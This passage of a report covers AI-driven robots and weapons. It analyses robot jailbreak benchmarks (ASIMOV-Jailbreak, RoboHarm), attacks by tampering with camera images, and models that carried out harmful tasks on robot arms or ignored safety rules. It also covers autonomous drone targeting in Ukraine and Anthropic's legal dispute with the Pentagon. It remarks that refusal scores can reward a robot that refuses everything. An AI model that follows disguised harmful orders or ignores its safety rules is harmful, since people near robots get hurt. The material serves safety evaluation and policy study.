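*ARC* calls such a test necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't certify a whole robot or establish what that robot may do at a particular site. Finding gaps helps the paper's case for its own additional checks, but this gap is real. A planner could reject every unsafe order and still direct a VLA that knocks a pan off the stove while carrying out a safe order. The original ASIMOV set and ASIMOV-2.0 require no movement, so even a perfect score would provide no information about grip, balance or stopping distance.

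### Two pairs of jailbreak figures

A *jailbreak* is an order worded to get around a model's rules. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which Google released with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, contains unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. It has 1,500 prompts, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

News reports give two pairs of results for ASIMOV-Jailbreak. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of the attempts, compared with 82% for the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News, which relays a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that Google did not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. None of the three reports explains the difference, but the lower pair is therefore more likely to come from the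 public set, and the higher pair from another test or way of counting.

The share of successful attacks fell sharply in both pairs, from 18% to 0.5% in one and from 26.5% to 1.2% in the other. On 1,500 prompts, the second pair would mean about 398 successful attacks falling to 18. It is less clear which robots benefit. Infobae describes Argon as supervising the robot's decisions, while EconoTimes reports that Google described it as a simulation engine for developing Gemini Robotics 2.5. At Mercedes-Benz, a Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the work, so Argon's score may not apply to that robot.

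An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, then

p(at least one success in 100 attempts) = 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If each attempt to make a robot obey a dangerous order has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A robot that locks itself or alerts a person after a few refused orders would be much harder to attack this way, but a test that scores each prompt separately doesn't measure this defense. A refusal score can also reward excessive caution. A robot that refused every order would be useless, yet it would score 100% on a set of purely unsafe requests.

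### Harmful orders without a disguise

Robocurve found in September 2026 that an attacker may not need a jailbreak. In its RoboHarm test, it gave Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and the VLA MolmoAct2 five dangerous tasks on real robot arms, including stabbing a baby doll and putting a metal screwdriver into a toaster. Each model received each task 20 times.

Claude refused the doll task every time, while Astra completed it in 17 of 20 trials, according to Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the two models together attempted 158 of 160 trials on the other four tasks. MolmoAct2 never refused on safety grounds, but it performed the tasks so poorly that it rarely caused harm.

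The doll task was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a humanlike target, so the test can't show which of the two made Claude refuse. The other tasks don't show whether a model missed the hazard or recognised it and obeyed anyway. Showing the same model the same images and asking whether the action was safe would help to distinguish these explanations. Its answers could differ from its behaviour, since Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models that did well on text questions did harm when they controlled a simulated robot.

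RoboHarm used only five scenes with one wording each, so its percentages don't transfer to robots in homes or factories. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that in a later Robocurve test of five models, tampering with the camera images raised the share of harmful orders the models attempted from 27% to as much as 97%. A model can't refuse an order because of a danger that its camera images don't show, so safety depends on camera security as well as the model's training.

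### Harm during ordinary tasks

Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a method that reviews a robot's reasoning while it works so that the robot can avoid hazards. According to Infobae, Google reports that safe task completion rose 33% with obstacles nearby and 43% with people nearby. The article doesn't give the starting rates or make clear whether the gains are relative or in percentage points.

The figures still limit how high the starting rates could have been, because no rate can exceed 100%. If the gains are relative, the robot previously completed at most 75% of tasks safely near obstacles (100 / 1.33) and at most 70% near people (100 / 1.43). If they are percentage points, the maximums are 67% and 57%. Either way, before the change the robot failed to finish safely at least a quarter of the time near obstacles and at least 30% of the time near people, though some of those tasks may have been unfinished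 rather than unsafe.

*LEASH* (2026) tests a system that gives safety rules to the model controlling a robot, and reports harm and safe success separately. In simulation, the system reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of harm from 11.23% to zero but raised its rate of safe success only from 78.99% to 80.80%. Most of the harmful runs apparently became harmless failures. That is an improvement for a robot near people, but the rate of safe success alone would not show most of it.

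On a physical robot, Astra and three other models each did no harm in 13 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of harm for any one of them could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. Grok 4.7 did harm in five of its 13 runs (38%), even with the safety rules.

Results from another model, GPT-6 Luna, show why clumsiness and judgement need separate tests. When the model carried a drink in the simulation, it planned a path around a laptop or keyboard, apparently because a spill could damage it. But it didn't finish these tasks, and in other runs it knocked over objects and collided with people.

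The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found a similar gap when it tested nine models controlling a simulated humanoid. In an experiment separate from its benchmark, it told the models that a dish was fragile. Seven of them broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the benchmark, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

Poor grasping is a likely cause, since the models had trouble grasping objects throughout the main benchmark. But "at least once" is a harsh criterion, because a model that breaks the dish in one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of breaking it at least once in ten attempts. Comparing the share of attempts in which the dish broke, with and without the warning, would show whether the warning made the models more careful.

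### Checks outside the model

Safety rules in a prompt work only if the model follows them. In some of the simulated runs for *LEASH*, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore them. A separate program can instead check each of the model's commands and block those that break a rule.

*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tests a language model that directs several robots, with and without an outside check on its commands. When the model had no list of the robots' skills, nearly half of the actions in its plans didn't match any real skill. With the list, 96% matched. But the versions without the check sent out 23% of the faulty steps and blocked none of the eight faults the researchers introduced, even when the model had all the relevant information. The version with the check blocked all eight and never blocked a valid command.

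Eight faults are too few to establish a failure rate. Like the checks in automated laboratories, this one can only catch dangers that someone has written a rule for. It would have trouble with the toaster example, because "insert the object in the slot" breaks no rule unless the program has identified the object as a metal screwdriver.

### Force limits and protective stops

Factories protected people from robots long before robots could interpret a scene. The traditional safeguard is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Where people and robots share a space, engineers limit the robot's speed and force or make it stop before anyone can reach it.

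ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016, sets force limits for 29 parts of the body. A robot may press on a hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, but on a face with only 65. ISO included this material in its revised standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The limits assume a known tool and a known job. An arm that stays below 140 newtons can still do serious harm if it is holding a knife or hot coffee, and a general-purpose robot may pick up either.

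A *protective stop* halts the robot when a sensor detects a person too close. The minimum distance depends on how far both can move before the robot is still:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance

Engineers usually assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, and they add a margin for sensor error. Without that margin, a robot moving at 1 metre a second that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly over 0.4 seconds needs 1.1 metres of separation to stop before contact. If the robot relies on a language model to detect the person and takes three seconds to react, the distance grows to about 8.6 metres.

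Reliability is the other obstacle to using a model for this. Many robot safety functions have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Engineers can show that a conventional circuit meets this limit by using the known failure rates of its parts and including a duplicate that takes over if one fails. A neural network doesn't have parts with known failure rates in this sense. Demonstrating the same rate by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years for one robot.

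Google's ER 2 can stop a humanoid when a person comes near, which Parada calls a key requirement of safety standards for robots that work with people. But Google DeepMind also says its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". This ability can supplement a certified sensor and brake but can't replace them.

### Robots that fall when they stop

The simplest emergency stop cuts the power. Brakes then lock an industrial arm's joints and hold it in place, but a two-legged robot falls whether its joints lock or go limp.

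If Agility's 175-centimetre Digit toppled like a uniform rod pivoting at its feet, the top would hit the floor at

speed = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.75) ≈ 7.2 metres a second

or about 26 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but Digit's 65 kilograms could still badly injure someone beside it.

A humanoid therefore needs a stop that keeps the motors running, at least until it has knelt or sat down. Until then, safety depends on the balance controller, which is often a learned policy. Engineers can treat learned software on an ordinary robot arm as unpredictable and add a conventional stop that doesn't depend on it, but a humanoid's stop may need the learned software to work.

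ISO 10218 was not written for this case. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO standards often take about three years to complete. The draft mainly covers stability, so it would not by itself settle how to approve a learned controller. In the meantime, companies can avoid much of the problem by keeping people away from the robot or, as Apptronik does, giving it a wheeled base.

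Updates make approval even harder. Reichwein (2026) argues in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* that a model's ability to adapt quickly to new robot bodies is a liability under safety standards, because evidence from one machine doesn't cover the next. Reichwein runs a company in the field and has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is hard to dispute for stopping distances and contact forces, which change with a robot's weight, brakes and hands even if the model stays the same.

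### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It binds anyone who sells machinery in the EU, whereas ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

The regulation calls learned behaviour "self-evolving". Manufacturers must consider how such behaviour could foreseeably change after the sale, and the machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must keep the records for a year.

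If machine learning performs a safety function, the strictest rule requires an independent body to assess that system before it is sold. Manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves. The rule could cover a learned system that the manufacturer relies on to detect people and stop the robot, but it would normally not cover a VLA that only sorts brackets while a conventional sensor and brake protect people. The rule's term "self-evolving" leaves room for dispute over whether it covers networks that stop learning before the sale, as most robot models do today.

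The regulation also covers changes that a robot's owner makes later, including digital ones. Anyone who alters a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan for takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Connecting a frontier model to an existing robot arm may take only new software, as Isola points out, but in the EU it could make a factory legally responsible for the safety of a robot it bought.

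## Drones that guide themselves in the war in Ukraine

Strike drones carry explosives to hurt people, unlike factory and household robots, which are designed to avoid it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a person or the software chose the target. Ukraine counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans*. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said drones carried out 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). People still steer many of these drones all the way to the target, but a growing number can finish an attack without a pilot.

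### Why jamming created a demand for autonomy

Ukraine's most common strike drone is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot sees through its camera and usually flies it straight into the target. Video and commands travel by radio, and a jammer can block both by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres. Pilots therefore tend to lose contact with a drone in its last seconds of flight, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Steep dives can break a satellite internet link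 too, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg.

Even when the link works, Bondar reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres.

One remedy is to connect the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. But the cable adds weight and limits range. Fibre is also in short supply, according to Yaroslav Azhniuk in *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, although Azhniuk's company, The Fourth Law, sells the main alternative, *terminal guidance*. This software steers a drone over the last part of its flight to a target that a person has chosen.

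Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia. Even the smallest drones can need up to six people to control and maintain them, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article in The Straits Times. Software that takes over some of the flying could let one person manage several drones.

### Who decides at each stage of a flight

Soldiers prepare and launch the drone, and for some types of target they also choose what it will hit before launch. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine’s drone forces targeting Russia’s battlefield rear* describes a soldier using a laptop to give each mid-range drone its target before a slingshot fired it. This method suits depots and bases, which are unlikely to move during the flight.

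The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone usually navigates by hand. Some drones can hold their height, speed and direction while they cross a jammed area. Long-range drones follow a planned route and can find their position without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored maps. But pilots still steer some drones over long distances. The pilot of the Zozulia, a mid-range drone the size of a small car, steers it over satellite internet and can be anywhere in Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*.

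The pilot watches the drone's video while searching for a target. Some software can point out possible targets, but the pilot decides whether to attack. With TFL-1, The Fourth Law's guidance module, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the chosen target. From then on, software tracks the target and flies the drone.

The pilot can change the aim until the link fails, after which nobody can correct or cancel the attack. The newest drones with TFL-1 can lock on from up to a kilometre away, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover that distance, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target.

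The table compares this kind of drone with a small group of drones run by software from the company Swarmer and with the Russian V2U drone.

| Stage | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Swarmer group | V2U, late 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | People | People | People |
| Navigation | Pilot, with some help from software | Software | Software |
| Search | Pilot, with some help from software | Scout drone, in a zone the operator sets | Software |
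| Choice of target | Pilot | Operator | Probably software |
| Final approach | Software | Software | Software |

A drone with terminal guidance follows a target that a person has chosen, whereas an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action. Public reports don't always make clear whether a person or the drone chooses the target. For example, Dnes.bg lists Ukraine's mid-range Hornet among drones that keep following a target their operator has marked. But in Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and use AI to direct them onto Russian targets "as they find them". By Brown's description, a person might choose only the area.

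### How many drones have guidance

In 2024 Ukraine started buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted to raise this share to at least half in 2025. It is unclear how close the military came.

TFL-1 costs $50 to $100, at most a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. About 20 Ukrainian brigades were using it by November 2025, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), which relays a report by Le Monde. The American company Auterion had supplied tens of thousands of its Skynode guidance kits by March 2026, The Straits Times reports. Ukraine's industry can make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), so even 80,000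 kits would equip only 1% of that number. Many other firms sell guidance too, so the total share of drones with guidance is probably higher.

By September 2026, Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January. It didn't give the starting number, so the share of successful strikes that used AI guidance can't be calculated from the increase. Ukraine averaged about 68,000 successful drone strikes a month in 2025. At that pace, guided strikes would make up 1.5% of the total if they had risen from 100 to 1,000 a month, and 44% if they had risen from 3,000 to 30,000.

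### The claim of a 70 to 80% hit rate

The best-known figures for the effect of guidance come from Bondar's study, which says autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The only support it gives is that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies "agreed that these figures are correct". The study doesn't report the number of launches, define success or compare drones with and without autonomous navigation under the same conditions. Some interviewees also worked for companies that make drones or guidance systems.

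How much guidance helps depends on the pilot's skill. According to the same study, FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. If guidance does raise the rate to 70–80%, it would make a less skilled pilot's drone about five to eight times as likely to succeed, but a highly skilled pilot's only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. Success here means getting within a reasonable radius of the target. A guided drone will probably hit a tank, but perhaps not where the armour is thin enough for the hit to destroy it.

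The few published counts differ. In one unit's tests of TFL-1, the first ten launches all hit their targets. The 412th Nemesis brigade later reported that about half of 20 launches had succeeded. With so few launches, the 95% confidence interval for the brigade's true success rate runs from about 27% to 73%. A rate of 70% is therefore just possible, but the brigade's result is a reason not to apply test figures to combat.

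The makers' own, more modest claim in 2026 is that TFL-1 makes missions two to four times as effective, which would raise 10–20% to between 20% and 80%. 24 Канал points out that they haven't explained how they tested this.

The best evidence from 2026 is an official trial with published rules. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed with two hits, and six of the seven did. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, its chance of passing is

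p(pass) = p² × (3 − 2p)

A pass rate of six in seven fits a hit rate of about 76%, in the middle of Bondar's range. But with only seven companies, there would have been a 6% chance of at least six passing even if every drone had hit only half the time. The ministry's account also doesn't mention jamming, decoys or anyone shooting at the drones.

Combat results are hard to measure because terminal guidance is most useful when the video link fails, and the pilot then can't see whether the drone hit. Another drone has to be watching to confirm a hit. If units mainly record the attacks they can see, their figures may leave out many failures.

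Success rates also change as the enemy adapts. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that the effectiveness of the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range drone, fell steeply over a long period before showing signs of recovery. A hit rate from early 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to late 2026, even if it was accurate then.

### What a swarm does in practice

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes news reports for routinely using "swarm" to describe large attacks by Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. Many drones flying at once are a swarm in the technical sense only if they coordinate with one another.

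Swarmer's software meets that definition on a small scale. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes a Wall Street Journal passage in which a Ukrainian officer, whose unit had used the software more than 100 times, said he typically flew three drones and other units had used up to eight. The company had tested the software with 25 drones.

In a typical attack, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. The operator sets an area to search, looks at targets marked in the scout's video and orders the strike. The scout maps a route for the bombers. The drones then determine which bomber attacks first and when to release the bombs, based on their distance from the target and their remaining battery power and bombs. They keep attacking until the software classifies the target as destroyed.

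The operator can abort the mission. But to limit exposure to jamming, the operator may be able to transmit only once a minute, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*. An order to stop could then arrive almost a minute late.

The same article describes a crew of an operator, a planner and a navigator. A swarm of three drones therefore has as many crew members as drones, so any saving in people would have to come mainly from larger swarms. Swarmer advertises one operator controlling hundreds of drones, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary*, but the swarms reported in combat are far smaller.

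Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, says people should choose the targets because the technology can't yet be trusted to judge a target's relevance. Danylo Tsvok, who directs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said in May 2026 that swarms were still in the test phase, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). But *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes them as a "battlefield staple". Small groups of drones have been used in combat repeatedly, but there is little evidence of large ones. Azhniuk calls swarms "completely overrated" and considers them only one part of a wider move to autonomy.

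Simpler systems may save more labour at present. Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, puts one operator in charge of a raid by five bombers. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes software that plans routes for a group of cargo drones and keeps them from colliding. The operator steers each drone only in the final minutes. The ministry says this helped one battalion double its deliveries in a month.

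### Russian drones

Russia has also built terminal guidance into cheap drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) describes the Molniya, a simple foam and plywood aircraft that volunteers first built in garages. The basic version cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for the better-known Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets.

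All mass-produced Molniya drones have basic AI functions. Once the operator locks onto a target, the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. It doesn't identify the object and would follow a bus as readily as an armoured vehicle, so the operator's choice of target is the only check on what the drone follows.

The Lancet's autonomy is less certain. One operator described a function called "Ira" that takes over during the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of Lancets attacking naval drones thought a person had probably steered the Lancets. Another company, Kronshtadt, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it had ever fielded one.

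The V2U is the strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon on either side. In March 2025, Bondar said "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. The 2026 report concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

The evidence that the V2U drone selects its own targets comes mainly from Ukrainian examinations of captured drones. V2Us from June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, through which an operator might have controlled them. Those from October and November had a computer that could run image-recognition software but no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have chosen a target during the flight. That alone doesn't rule out an attack on coordinates that soldiers entered before launch, but CSIS also cites the drone's software and its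 behaviour in combat as evidence that it selects targets.

V2Us can fly in groups of six or seven. They have coloured markings on their wings, which they may use to recognise one another without radio. The Straits Times describes the colours as a ranking, in which the first drone attacks the most important target and the next takes over if the first misses. CSIS treats the use of the markings as an inference from what observers have seen.

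In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS presents this as a sign that the drones chose their own target. However, the incident predates the examinations that found modems in V2Us, so an operator may have been able to intervene. The later drones are better evidence of autonomy because they could not receive orders.

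Newer Russian drones may go further. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, detects and strikes targets by itself. Reports on Russian drones rely heavily on Ukrainian sources, and reports on Ukrainian drones rely heavily on their makers and the defence ministry. All of these sources have reasons to emphasise what the drones can do.

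### Vision models on board and language models on the ground

The models on these drones are small vision networks that find or follow objects in camera images. They can't discuss a mission or interpret an order in words. Ukrainian companies prefer small models because they run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. As with delivery drones, a large language model would be too big to run on board, and running it in a data centre would require a radio link, which jamming can break.

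Small models are also used on the ground to analyse drone video. The Avengers team at Ukraine's defence ministry found that several specialised models did this more accurately than a single large one. The software helps pick out the video streams with the most activity, but people still did most of the analysis in 2025. Dev.ua reports that more than 100 companies are training AI through Brave1 Dataroom, a joint project of the ministry and the American software company Palantir.

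The evidence for language models is weaker. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, extracts names and places from the transcripts and from soldiers' group chats, and puts them on a shared map. Its founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, estimates that it cuts human labour by 99%. CSIS describes the technique as natural language processing, a term that also covers methods much older than chatbots, so it isn't clear how much of the work a large language model does.

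CSIS reports that developers in Russia adapt downloadable language models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, into applications for government and military use. This is better evidence that language models are involved, but it doesn't show that one has planned a strike. Planning can still take a lot of human work. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, said he received 15- to 20-page plans with minute-by-minute instructions from analysts he had never met.

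### Harm to civilians

Guidance could protect civilians by reducing misses. A drone that loses its pilot may come down anywhere along its path with its explosives. The average number of misses for every hit is

misses per hit = (1 − p) / p

where p is the hit rate. At 15%, there are almost six misses per hit, and at 75% there is one for every three hits. Even at the 50% that the Nemesis brigade reported, there would be only one miss per hit. This benefit depends on the pilot having chosen a military target and on the software staying locked onto it.

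Autonomy can also help defend cities. In a combat trial in the Kharkiv region, a Ukrainian interceptor drone destroyed a Shahed with 95% of the process automated and one click from its operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. The Shahed had nobody on board, so the main danger to civilians was from falling wreckage or the interceptor hitting the wrong aircraft.

The danger is greater when software looks for vehicles or people on the ground. A vision model can recognise a van without detecting whether it carries ammunition or a family. It may also fail to recognise people. An engineer in the Nemesis brigade said that recognising them reliably would require better cameras than those on the brigade's drones. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could endanger civilians or the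 drone's own side.

More accurate drones could still increase total harm if they make attacks cheaper and more frequent. If guidance halved the risk to civilians in each strike but tripled the number of strikes, civilian harm would rise by 50%. The number of Ukrainian mid-range strikes quadrupled between February and May 2026, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. Many target supply vehicles on roads that civilians may also use.

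Supporters reply that Ukraine can't judge these risks as if it were at peace. Soldiers who stay away from the front are less likely to die, and Azhniuk compares the race for full autonomy to the race for the atomic bomb, in which the worst outcome would have been for the aggressor to win. These points support developing the technology, but they don't settle whether software should choose targets near civilians.

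The available data don't show whether guidance makes strikes safer for civilians either. CSIS says that Russia kept deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties, but it doesn't report how many people were hurt in the May 2025 incident. Ukraine's total of 819,737 strikes counts only successes, so it doesn't show how many drones missed or how many civilians were hit. To answer the question, researchers would need to compare civilian casualties per launch for self-guided and human-steered drones used against similar targets. Those figures would be hardest to collect for the attacks that matter most, in which the drone has lost its link to its operator and nobody sees what it hits.

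## The Pentagon, AI companies and frontier models in weapons

Small, single-purpose vision networks guide attack drones in Ukraine, whereas the American military first used frontier models for desk work. Intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 for tasks such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In early 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, over what else the military could use Claude for.

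### Two restrictions

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

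That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each restriction in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to surveillance on the grounds that the law has fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to follow the law would not prevent what Anthropic feared.

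Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". The main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that the frontier models of the time were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. Better models could eventually remove this objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

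The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He called the demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes a "simple, common-sense request" that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising military operations. If both sides were sincere, they disagreed more about whether a supplier could write limits stricter than the law into a contract than about what the military would do with Claude that year.

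### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because Hegseth would be treating the company as a danger to national security and its product as essential.

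Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

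Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo gave the reasons for the designation, emailed Amodei about new contract language, saying "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal. Pentagon offices received orders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On March 9, the company sued in two courts.

### Two laws and two rulings

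Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws. One is section 3252 of Title 10, which covers military procurement. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under it.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
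| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

The early decisions also differed. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation on April 8. The D.C. Circuit traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to change its terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United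 States Department of War*.

Lin's final ruling in August found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The official justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found the government's later behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model by April. Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

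Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of the D.C. Circuit's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that FASCSA's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company could be a risk even if it restricted Claude with "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law to cover deception and subversion, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Otherwise, she argued, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

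The rulings differ partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the judges also disagreed about the facts, which the wording doesn't explain. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for its punishment. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

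On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

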